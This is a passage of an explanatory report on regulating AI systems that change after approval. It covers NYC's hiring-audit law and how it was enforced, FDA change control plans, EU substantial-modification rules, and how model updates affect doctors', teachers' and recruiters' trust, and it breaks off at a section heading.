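Colorado's AI Act would have covered updates by requiring deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects every year and again within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 but warned that different rules in each state could burden developers, and he urged legislators to amend it before it took effect. Legislators could not agree on amendments in August 2025 and moved the start from February to June 30, 2026. In May 2026 they repealed the act and replaced it with a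 different law, so no deployer ever had to carry out the assessments.

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state laws in court. In the order, Trump argued that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and criticized Colorado's law in particular. That is a reasonable argument for a national law, but the order did not create one for hiring or education, and it can't repeal a state law by itself. It is hard to judge how much the order contributed to Colorado's repeal, because the governor had wanted changes since 2024.

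Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that state and local regulatory activity was still growing in August 2026. Since January, Illinois has required employers to notify employees about AI in employment decisions, but it left the timing, content and delivery of the notices to later rules. By mid-June the state had postponed those rules, although it had already published a draft. Connecticut's law takes effect on October 1, 2027. Earlier versions of its bill would have required employers to give the main reasons for an adverse decision, and the speed of AI development does not explain why the final version dropped that requirement.

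### An audit can describe an old version

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force long enough to show how such rules work in practice. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment in hiring or promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must notify candidates, have an independent bias audit from the past year, and publish a summary of the audit.

The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The main result is the impact ratio:

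impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.80. If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks people who would do the job well. It can also miss unequal treatment of individuals, as the experiment with invented applicants' names showed.

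Local Law 144 does not require an employer to take any specific action in response to a low ratio, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact.

The audit normally uses data from the tool's past use, and an employer can rely on it for a year. An employer could therefore audit the tool in January 2026 using applications from 2025, and still rely on that audit in January 2027, when its oldest scores would be two years old. The guidance sets no rule for updates. The published summary must give the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool, but it doesn't have to identify the version.

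Suppose the tool in the example is updated at the start of October. It still selects 30% of men but now selects only 18% of women, so the ratio falls to 0.60. An audit of data up to September would show 0.80. If equal numbers apply each month, an audit of the whole calendar year would show that the tool selected 22.5% of women, a ratio of 0.75. No version had that ratio, and nobody reading the summary could tell that the current version is much worse.

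The city could require a new audit after each update. The calculations would take minutes, but collecting enough applicants would take longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 30% and 24% with a conventional significance test, an auditor needs roughly 850 men and 850 women. For a group that makes up 2% of applicants, the smallest share that auditors can't leave out, detecting a gap of that size takes about 20,000 applicants in total. A national retailer might receive that many in weeks, but most employers would not receive that many between updates a few months apart.

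City rules offer some ways around this. An employer may use an audit that pools several employers' data if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. But the pooled employers may have used different versions of the tool and hired for different kinds of jobs. When there is too little past data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. The city has not defined "statistically significant", and it has set no requirements for test data, explaining in its guidance that it wants to leave room for good practice to develop in a fast-moving field. That freedom makes sense for a new kind of audit, but it also means that two audits of the same tool may not be comparable.

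### What happened when New York City enforced its law

New York City was slow to enforce its law on automated hiring tools. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Delays Enforcement of Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* (2022) reports that the city postponed enforcement from January to April 2023 and planned a second public hearing because the draft rules had drawn so many comments. The second draft drew another 175 pages of comments, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The city issued its final rules on April 6, 2023, and began enforcement on July 5, about 19 months after the law passed. The delay was partly useful, because the hearings gave employers, auditors and civil rights groups a say on what was then a new and undefined kind of audit.

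*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from only 13. These figures are hard to interpret because an employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool.

Employers can largely decide the last point for themselves. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule a human conclusion. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the ranking as one factor among several, and outsiders cannot check. But a recruiter who opens only the top 50 of 600 applications has in effect let the software reject the other 550. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024)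 quotes the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who said that the law "has no teeth" and that many employers were using this loophole.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department responsible had examined 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same material and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting.

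These were only possible violations, and one company could account for several. The sample came from lists, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had already published audits. It therefore shows how well the department checked companies that had made some effort to comply, but not how many others should have published an audit and didn't.

For those companies, the department depended on complaints, and it received very few. A spokesperson told Columbia News Service in 2024 that it had received none. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

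Even a perfect phone line would not have solved the problem. In its guidance, the department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant who received no notice will rarely know that there was a tool, let alone its name. Secretly using an unaudited tool, the worst violation, is therefore the least likely to produce a complaint.

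The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better routing of complaints, checks on whether employers renew their annual audits, and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why complaints were rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. Those refusals undermine its claim about non-compliance, because a department that waits for complaints it seldom receives will not find widespread violations even if they exist.

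### How much of the delay is due to speed

Most of the failures in New York City had little to do with regulators' ability to keep pace with AI. Calls would have gone to the wrong office even if no developer had updated a hiring tool since 2021. The department's staff also had a formal workbook for investigations and access to experts at the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that they used neither in these reviews.

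Staffing and expertise explain more of the lag. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to fill the gap. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she called the subject "outside the scope of the agency." The city had assigned the law to an agency that mostly licenses businesses and protects consumers and workers.

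Later events suggest that more was possible. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, appointed Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. Within weeks of Levine's appointment, the city and the department announced a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay, and one company agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 workers. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) notes that the department also emphasized monthly reporting to spot violations quickly. By November, the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

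A monthly report would catch most updates to a hiring tool far sooner than an annual audit does. The comparison has limits, since pay is easier to check than bias and the settlement built on the previous administration's work. Still, the same agency has shown that it can check more than once a year on companies whose software affects thousands of people.

It is less clear whether hiring tools will get the same attention. Gibson Dunn's April 2026 account of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's activity mentions no case under Local Law 144. The department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers July 2026 to June 2027, lists no change to the rules on hiring tools, so the gap on updates is likely to remain until at least mid-2027.

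There are some signs that New York City is starting to act. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October 2026 report in The Chief, a New York labor newspaper, describes Levine's strategy as enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies. The City Council has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees through Local Law No. 25 (2026).

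Politics would slow regulation even if the technology did not change. According to Askland's introduction, legislators often care most about re-election, and regulators may put their own interests ahead of the purposes of the rules they enforce. Colorado's repeal and Connecticut's decision not to require reasons were choices by elected legislators. Opponents of such duties can defend those choices on their merits, because paperwork costs money and may do little for applicants. But they can't fairly claim that the technology moved too fast for any alternative.

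Fast releases impose some limits that money can't remove. A small employer will not have enough applicants to test each version, no matter how many inspectors the city hires. Standards take time to negotiate and may describe last year's systems by the time they are published. A regulator would need either far more staff or far fewer releases to examine every version of every product in advance.

Most of the delays in New York, Colorado and Brussels had causes other than the pace of releases. Even at the current pace, authorities could have routed complaints properly, required a report of each update and searched for employers that publish nothing. If New York City did all this, it could establish that an employer had a valid audit, but an applicant would still not know whether the audit covered the version of the tool that rejected them.

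## When an approval still covers a changed product

A regulator authorizes a medical product after examining evidence about one version. Each later update therefore raises the question of whether the updated product is still the one the regulator authorized.

Whether an approval still covers a changed product depends on what has to stay the same. If it is the exact software, any update ends the approval. If it is only the purpose, such as helping radiologists find breast cancer, the developer could replace the whole model and keep the approval. A regulator could also require a new version to perform at least as well as the old one, or require the developer to follow an agreed procedure when changing it. US and EU rules combine these tests in different ways.

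### Freezing a model or letting it change

In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (Science, 2019), Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen described a choice that a regulator faces after finding a system safe and effective. The regulator can authorize only the version it examined, or it can let the developer sell a system that goes on learning. They called this the update problem. A locked model remains the version the regulator examined, but it can't adapt when patients or equipment change. A model that keeps learning can adapt, but the regulator's evidence soon describes an earlier version. Babic and colleagues argued that regulators should focus less on planning for future changes and more on monitoring risks continuously, since drift can make even a locked model less safe.

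The FDA has mostly chosen to keep AI devices frozen, meaning that they don't keep learning after approval. As of November 2024 it had approved no device that learns continuously, according to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate. But developers still change frozen products, and some changes need a new review. By the end of 2024, makers of the 1,678 devices that had gone through the FDA's strictest route had filed 53,315 supplements for changes affecting safety or effectiveness, according to figures in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025). That is about 32 per device, though few of those devices use AI.

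Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, studied all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. The median review took 151 days under the common 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and 372 days under the De Novo route, which is for new types of device. A developer who submitted three updates a year would often have the next one ready before the FDA had finished reviewing the last.

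### How a change control plan works

The FDA uses predetermined change control plans to avoid this delay. A developer submits a plan with its application for the device, and if the FDA authorizes both, the developer can make the changes listed in the plan without applying again. The first plans appeared in 2020, years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

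Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and wants to retrain it every year. Its plan would have three parts.

The first part of the plan describes the modifications, which can include new inputs or newly compatible equipment as well as retraining. "Improve the model" would be too vague, but "retrain the same model on X-rays from more hospitals" might be specific enough. The company also has to state whether it will install updates automatically or by hand, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

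The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the company will collect and label new X-rays, keep the test cases separate from the training cases, retrain the model, test it and release it. It also sets acceptance criteria, such as a sensitivity no more than two percentage points below that of the authorized version. If the retrained model misses the criteria, the company can't release it under the plan.

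The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It has to cover the combined effect of all the changes, because two updates that are harmless on their own may interact.

Setting the criteria in advance matters because otherwise a company could look at the results and then pick whichever measure made the new version look best. But the company still runs the test and decides whether the new version has passed. The FDA has checked the process that produces each version but not the version itself, because it doesn't see the results before release and can only inspect the records later.

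A plan can cover only changes meant to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and the device has to keep its intended use. If the company wanted its software to detect tuberculosis too, it would normally need a new application. For a smaller change that the plan doesn't list, the ordinary rules apply. Under the 510(k) route, a company needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company makes that judgment first and records its reasons, so an unlisted update can reach hospitals without FDA review if the company considers it minor.

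US law also limits which version of a device other companies can use for comparison. A company that wants to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one can compare it only with the version from before any changes under a plan, even though hospitals can buy the updated version. Without this rule, a series of changes that the FDA had never reviewed individually could gradually shift the standard for a whole class of devices.

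According to Carvalho and colleagues, the FDA also recommends that labeling tell users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan. After an update, the labeling should explain what changed, what evidence supports the change, and how well the new version performs. A public summary should list the planned changes, the tests and the acceptance criteria. This information mainly helps hospitals, since few patients read device labeling. The public summaries also omit a lot, and only 49 of the 168 that Almarie and colleagues examined gave both sensitivity and specificity. For the rest, outsiders may lack the starting figures they need to judge whether an update made the device better or worse.

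### Fibresolve, a device updated under its plan

Fibresolve checks chest computed tomography (CT) scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. When a scan is inconclusive, a patient may need a surgical biopsy, which can be fatal. The FDA authorized the first version, with a change control plan, in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan. The research team included staff from the developer, IMVARIA.

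Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 has the same purpose but adds a second neural network of a different type, which also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath). Version 2 then combines the two networks' results. If any of the extra information is missing, version 1 handles the case alone.

The new version's sensitivity had to be significantly above 30% and its specificity significantly above 80%, the same requirements that version 1 had met. It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, allowing for chance. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients whose scans had supported the original authorization.

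| Patients | Version 1 correct | Version 2 correct | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With IPF (83) | 34 | 37 | 4 | 1 |
| With other lung diseases (217) | 188 | 191 | 4 | 1 |

Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, so version 2 passed. The study doesn't list the positive and negative flips in the last two columns, but they follow from its totals and confidence intervals. Both negative flips involved thin-slice scans, the kind Fibresolve is meant for.

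The improvement could be chance. If the two versions were equally good, ten changed results would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time. The study gives a p-value of 1.00, but that seems to come from comparing how many patients each version marked as having IPF. Both marked 63, but not all the same patients.

In practice, the fixed minimum was stricter than the 10-point margin, which would let sensitivity fall from 41% to almost 31%. To show at the usual 5% level that its sensitivity is above 30%, a version has to detect at least 33 of the 83 patients with IPF. Version 1 detected 34, so version 2 could detect at most one fewer and still pass. A fixed minimum also prevents a slow decline in which each update is slightly worse than the one before but never by enough to fail.

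However, neither test limits how many people's correct results an update can overturn. A version that detected eight new patients but missed eight whom version 1 had found would probably have passed both tests, even though it would have been wrong about nearly a quarter of the patients version 1 got right. A developer could add a maximum negative flip rate to its acceptance criteria without further testing, because it already runs both versions on the same cases.

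Reusing the 300 patients made the comparison quick and precise, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues point out that a new clinical study for every revision would take far longer. But the scans came from collections assembled between 2005 and 2018, so they can't show how either version performs with newer scanners. Repeated use also weakens the test, because each time the developer learns which changes raise the score for these patients. After ten updates, the model might work better for them than for other patients. The procedure Carvalho and colleagues describe avoids some of this by adding new cases to the test set for each update.

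### Few devices have a plan

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a change control plan, according to Almarie and colleagues. US companies had plans for 24% of their devices (17 of 71), compared with 11% (11 of 97) for companies elsewhere. In radiology, the largest field, only 12% of devices (15 of 125) had one.

Carvalho and colleagues count only 15 AI devices with plans among all those authorized up to the end of 2024, which can't be right if 28 received one in that year alone. The count by Almarie and colleagues is probably better, because they read each device's public summary. But it covers only one year and predates the August 2025 guidance, which may have encouraged more companies to write plans.

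Developers can still change a device that has no plan. They can apply again for a large change or decide that a small one doesn't need an application. Some may prefer this, because writing a plan means predicting improvements before the first version is on sale.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines which changes require a new assessment, rather than asking developers to get permission for a list of changes. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if it was not planned for in the first assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Carvalho and colleagues note that changes the developer set out at the first assessment don't count.

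Suppose a developer has assessed a résumé ranker for shortlisting job applicants. The developer retrains it every three months on recent applications, as the original documents said it would, and stays within the limits they set. This is not a substantial modification, even though every parameter in the model may change. If the developer then starts selling the same model, unchanged, to help employers choose whom to dismiss, the model needs a new assessment because its purpose is new.

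Unplanned changes to the software are harder to classify. If the developer replaces the ranker's language model, the change is substantial only if it affects compliance with requirements such as accuracy or human oversight. The Act doesn't specify how much accuracy would have to change. Carvalho and colleagues criticize this vagueness, and the Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on the subject.

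Developers of hiring and education systems normally carry out the assessment themselves. So even when an update is clearly a substantial modification, the developer usually just checks its own product again. National authorities can investigate later, but no outsider has to examine the new version before it processes people's applications or essays.

Medical software gets more scrutiny. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an outside certification body, called a notified body, checks most diagnostic software. The AI Act adds its requirements to that check instead of creating a second one. But the device rules have their own test for changes, based on factors such as safety and performance. So even if a retraining is not a substantial modification under the AI Act because the developer planned it, it may still need the notified body's approval. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that EU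 law gives developers much less detail than the FDA does on how to plan changes.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin (December 2027 for hiring and education) until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030 even without such a change. A developer therefore has a reason to release its product before the deadline and to describe later updates as small. The developer might also put off an update that would help people, because it would bring the product under the Act.

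### When another company changes the model

A change control plan works best when the developer decides what will change. But a product built on a general-purpose model may change because the supplier replaced the model. The developer may not know what data the supplier used or which behaviors changed, so it could hardly have described the change in a plan written two years earlier.

The FDA has little experience with such products. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none that used generative AI, which produces text or images. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies apply to the FDA, disagrees in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), citing an UpDoc product that includes a language model and was cleared in December 2025. The two may be using different definitions,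 since Innolitics explains that UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the treatment.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. The FDA states on its web page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Covington expects formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices that change in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

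The paper starts from the premise that a company has to prove the safety of its finished device, not of the underlying model. This makes sense because the same language model can behave differently with different instructions and safeguards. It also means a new model from the supplier could invalidate the safety evidence for every product that uses it, even if the supplier's tests show an improvement.

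#### Testing the device again

Under one proposal, the company would test its device before authorization on a fixed set of tasks, covering areas such as medical knowledge, recognizing emergencies and staying within its intended use. It would repeat the tests after a change to the model or its instructions and compare the results, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The FDA is also considering periodic tests even when nobody has reported a change, which could catch an update that the supplier didn't announce.

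What the company would have to do next is still undecided. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes possibilities ranging from only documenting the change in the company's own records to getting the FDA's authorization before using the new model. Waiting for authorization could be impractical if the supplier switches off the old model before the FDA has decided.

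Repeated tests also have weaknesses. A newer language model may have seen a public test's questions and answers during training, in which case a higher score doesn't mean better care. Innolitics notes that the discussion paper mentions this problem. The grading also has to stay the same, because changing an AI judge's instructions can change the results, as it did in the AI scribe audit.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) raises the more basic objection that acceptance criteria should come from a specification of what the device is supposed to do. But the paper doesn't explain how to write one for a device whose outputs vary and may keep changing. Without a specification, a company can show that a new version scores as well as the old one but not that either score is good enough.

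#### Files on the underlying models

The second proposal is a way for the FDA to get information that a model's supplier has but the device's developer doesn't. Suppliers could voluntarily send the FDA a confidential file on a model, including its training data, known failures, test results for different groups of people and commitments to give notice of updates. A device company could then refer to the file in its application without seeing the contents. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can give the FDA its recipe without giving it to the drug company.

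A file would help reviewers and could serve many devices, but it would not authorize the model for any medical use. Suppliers also might not bother to provide one, since a model company with hundreds of millions of ordinary users has little to gain from disclosing its training data for a few medical customers. Innolitics reports that the paper acknowledges this limited incentive and raises the question of what would make a voluntary file useful. The capsule comparison is also imperfect because a capsule's recipe rarely changes, while a file on a language model could be out of date within weeks.

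#### Less evidence before release, more monitoring afterwards

The most far-reaching question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating tests, checking for declining performance and having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases.

Innolitics favors this exchange. It argues that a study done months before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring after launch can find failures nobody predicted. It also points out that early studies can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics has a commercial interest in easier applications, but its first argument is sound for a product whose model may change soon after the study ends.

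Monitoring a device after release in place of some testing beforehand works much better for some errors than for others. If a device starts to recommend too many emergency visits, a hospital could notice within days. A rise in missed cancers takes far longer to confirm, and patients would meanwhile bear a risk that the company had not ruled out before release.

The monitoring also might not happen. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are already looser than they should be and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Lenz notes that the FDA may need new legal powers to require the monitoring it describes, and that the agency has suggested a similar exchange for other devices before but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. If the FDA accepted less evidence upfront but couldn't enforce monitoring, patients would face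 more uncertainty without the protection that monitoring was meant to provide.

#### What the comments asked for

More than 500 comments had arrived by the time RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, published its report *GenAI*. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, developers are best placed to evaluate their products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

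Businesses asked for clearer boundaries. The FDA has suggested sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the idea but warns that sharp lines between categories would lead companies to design products around those lines instead of the actual risks. The same could happen with updates if replacing a model required authorization but rewriting its instructions did not, since developers would have a reason to make large changes through the instructions.

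New monitoring duties will probably meet resistance. When the FDA asked about monitoring AI devices, the industry group AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements", according to Healthcare Dive, and argued that existing quality rules already provide strong mechanisms. Those rules require manufacturers to check their own design changes, but they are less suited to changes a supplier makes without the manufacturer's knowledge.

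Many companies avoid the question. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. Hospitals can use such tools today, and the tools have no FDA authorization that a change to the underlying model could exceed.

### Exams and hiring tests

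US schools and employers are in the same position, since almost none of their AI systems has an approval that an update could make out of date. But test developers have long faced a similar problem. An exam board writes new questions every year and still has to treat a score of 600 this year as equal to a 600 last year.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by three US professional associations, call for test developers to monitor whether changing conditions have made a test less valid, and to revise or withdraw it if so. A test doesn't need revision merely because it is old. After a revision, developers should tell users what changed and how comparable the old and new scores are. If an algorithm scores complex answers such as essays, its developer should document the reasoning and evidence behind it.

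To make scores comparable from year to year, exam boards use a statistical method called equating. They might put some of the same questions in both years' exams, use the answers to work out which exam was harder, and adjust the scores. In *Applications of Item Response Theory to Practical Testing Problems* (1980), the psychometrician Frederic Lord proposed that equating should count as successful only if it doesn't matter to any student which version they take. Among students of equal ability, whether weak or strong, both versions must produce the same spread of scores, not just the same average. Lord also proved that two imperfect tests can meet this condition exactly only if they were already interchangeable, so exam boards accept an approximation.

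Lord's condition is stricter in one way than the criteria in Fibresolve's plan, because an update fails if it helps some kinds of students at the expense of others, even when the totals improve. A school could roughly check an essay marker against this condition by having the old and new models mark the same few hundred essays and comparing the results at each level of ability. Rescaling the new marks to match the old average would not be enough, as Sunkavalli's attempt to correct a harsh model showed.

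The associations can't force anyone to follow their standards, and the developer of an AI detector could argue that the standards don't apply to detectors, which don't test what a student knows. State exams such as Texas's have some outside oversight because federal law requires states to report significant changes to their school plans, including new academic assessments. The law doesn't specify whether a new scoring engine for an existing exam counts. No similar requirement covers the marking tools that teachers choose themselves.

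Hiring is covered by an older set of rules, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. They define a selection procedure broadly enough to include a résumé ranker. An employer can validate a procedure by, for example, showing that people who score well on it go on to do the job well. The guidelines set no fixed period after which a validity study becomes outdated. They state that there are "no absolutes" and that employers should consider all the circumstances, including changes in the job and the labor market.

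The guidelines date from when a test changed only if someone printed a new one, and they don't mention software that changes every few months. A court might well decide that a study of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. But employers generally have to validate a procedure only if it has an adverse impact on a racial, ethnic or sex group. An employer whose ranker selects all groups at similar rates doesn't have to show that the ranker picks good workers, before or after an update.

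Without an approval or a duty to revalidate, the deployer has to decide whether old evidence still applies, usually with only the developer's account of what has changed. A university that uses Turnitin's AI detector might defend it in 2026 by citing an accuracy study from 2023. Turnitin has updated the detector several times since that study, and no rule requires the company or the university to repeat it.

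## What doctors, teachers and recruiters can know after an update

When regulators can't check every version, hospitals, schools and employers usually rely on a person to check each result. A radiologist reads the mammogram, a teacher looks over the mark and a recruiter decides whom to interview. These checks work only if the reviewer has some idea which results are likely to be wrong, and an update can change which results those are.

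### Update opacity

Many machine learning models are opaque before anyone updates them. A neural network can have millions of parameters, and even an expert who inspects them generally can't say why a given input leads to a given output. Philosophers call this inference opacity. Hatherley defines update opacity as a special case in which experts can't say why the current version gives a different output than an earlier version did for the same input.

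Tools that explain a single version of a model can't explain why its output changed after an update. A heat map laid over a mammogram can mark the region that most affected today's score, but it can't show why the same image scored lower last month.

Hatherley, drawing on earlier work with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, distinguishes changes in a system over time from differences between sites, such as two hospitals that have each retrained their own copy. Even the order in which a model processes its training cases can alter the result. A doctor can relearn how a system behaves after it changes. But if it differs between two hospitals, a doctor who works at both needs a separate set of expectations for each, and what she learns at one can mislead her at the other.

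Hatherley's argument has three premises: users learn from experience when to trust a system, an update can make what they learned false, and they often can't tell when this has happened. If all three are true, users may keep trusting the system in cases where it has become worse.

Critics could call this a double standard, since senior doctors also change their advice and clinical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that colleagues can ask a senior doctor for reasons, that a small update can drastically change a model's outputs, and that one model affects far more cases than one doctor. He accepts that unexplained changes by people also cause trouble. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, frequent changes to protective equipment rules confused hospital staff and made them distrustful.

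### How quickly reviewers find out about errors

People can learn when to trust a system only if they find out when it was wrong. A radiologist who recalls a woman for more tests usually learns within weeks whether she has cancer. A radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for two years, or ever.

Such errors are also rare. In the Norwegian comparison of Transpara 1.7 and 2.1, 11 screen-detected cancers lost the top score among 117,709 examinations. A radiologist who read 10,000 examinations a year would see about one such case in that time. She would also see about 50 more healthy women with the top score, or one a week on top of the usual 18 or 19. She probably wouldn't notice either change from experience.

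A teacher who reads the essay can immediately compare her own mark with the system's. She would soon notice a change like the average drop of 133 points out of 1,000 between two versions of Claude Sonnet. An update that raised some marks and lowered others would be harder to spot, and she can't be sure that her own mark is right. She can learn much less about an AI detector, because she may discover that an accusation was false only if the student can prove it.

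A recruiter waits months to see how new employees perform and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. If an update moves a strong applicant from 30th place to 300th, a recruiter who opens only the top 50 applications sees a list that looks as good as before.

Of the three, a teacher who marks essays is the most likely to learn when to trust a system, and a recruiter is the least likely. A recruiter who never learned which rankings to doubt has no such knowledge for an update to make outdated. That doesn't make updates safer in hiring, because this recruiter wasn't catching many of the old version's errors either.

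### A more accurate system and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to the hospital. Over a year, she learns she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about them, even though the software is more accurate overall.

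An experiment tested this idea with a computer game. Online workers judged whether boxes on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Marvin's errors followed a pattern that players had to discover, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Players could instead pay for a perfect answer and break even. They saw the result after every box.

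Halfway through 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the updated Marvin made only some of its old errors, such as those on small blue squares, and their scores improved. Other players got a version that made new errors, and they scored worse than players whose Marvin stayed at 80% because they had to learn a new pattern. Their scores then stabilized.

Relying on old knowledge after an update can cost a player most of their earnings. Before the update, a player who knew the pattern would accept 80 of every 100 answers and earn $3.20. Suppose the new version is right about all 20 boxes it used to get wrong, but wrong about 15 others. A player who keeps the old rule accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earns 20 cents, while a player who trusts Marvin every time earns $1.

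Bansal and colleagues designed the game so that nobody could judge the boxes by eye. This isolates what people learn about the AI, but it probably exaggerates the effect for a radiologist, who can look at the image, or a teacher, who can read the essay. The instant feedback probably makes the effect too small, because players could relearn the pattern far faster than a doctor, teacher or recruiter could.

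The players did well once they knew where Marvin made mistakes, even though they never knew why. This suggests that a reviewer can do without the full explanation in Hatherley's definition.

A later experiment with real software found a small benefit from a better model instead of a loss. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to find matches for American Civil War portraits using one of two Microsoft face recognition models. The new model found 76% of the correct matches in their benchmark, compared with 54% for the old one. But people using the new model identified only 63% of the matches it showed them, compared with 56% for the old one, and wrongly accepted about as many strangers with either. The experiment did not replicate the game, because each participant did only eight searches and the model could switch between any two of them, so nobody had time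 to build up habits that an update could upset.

### Noticing that something has changed

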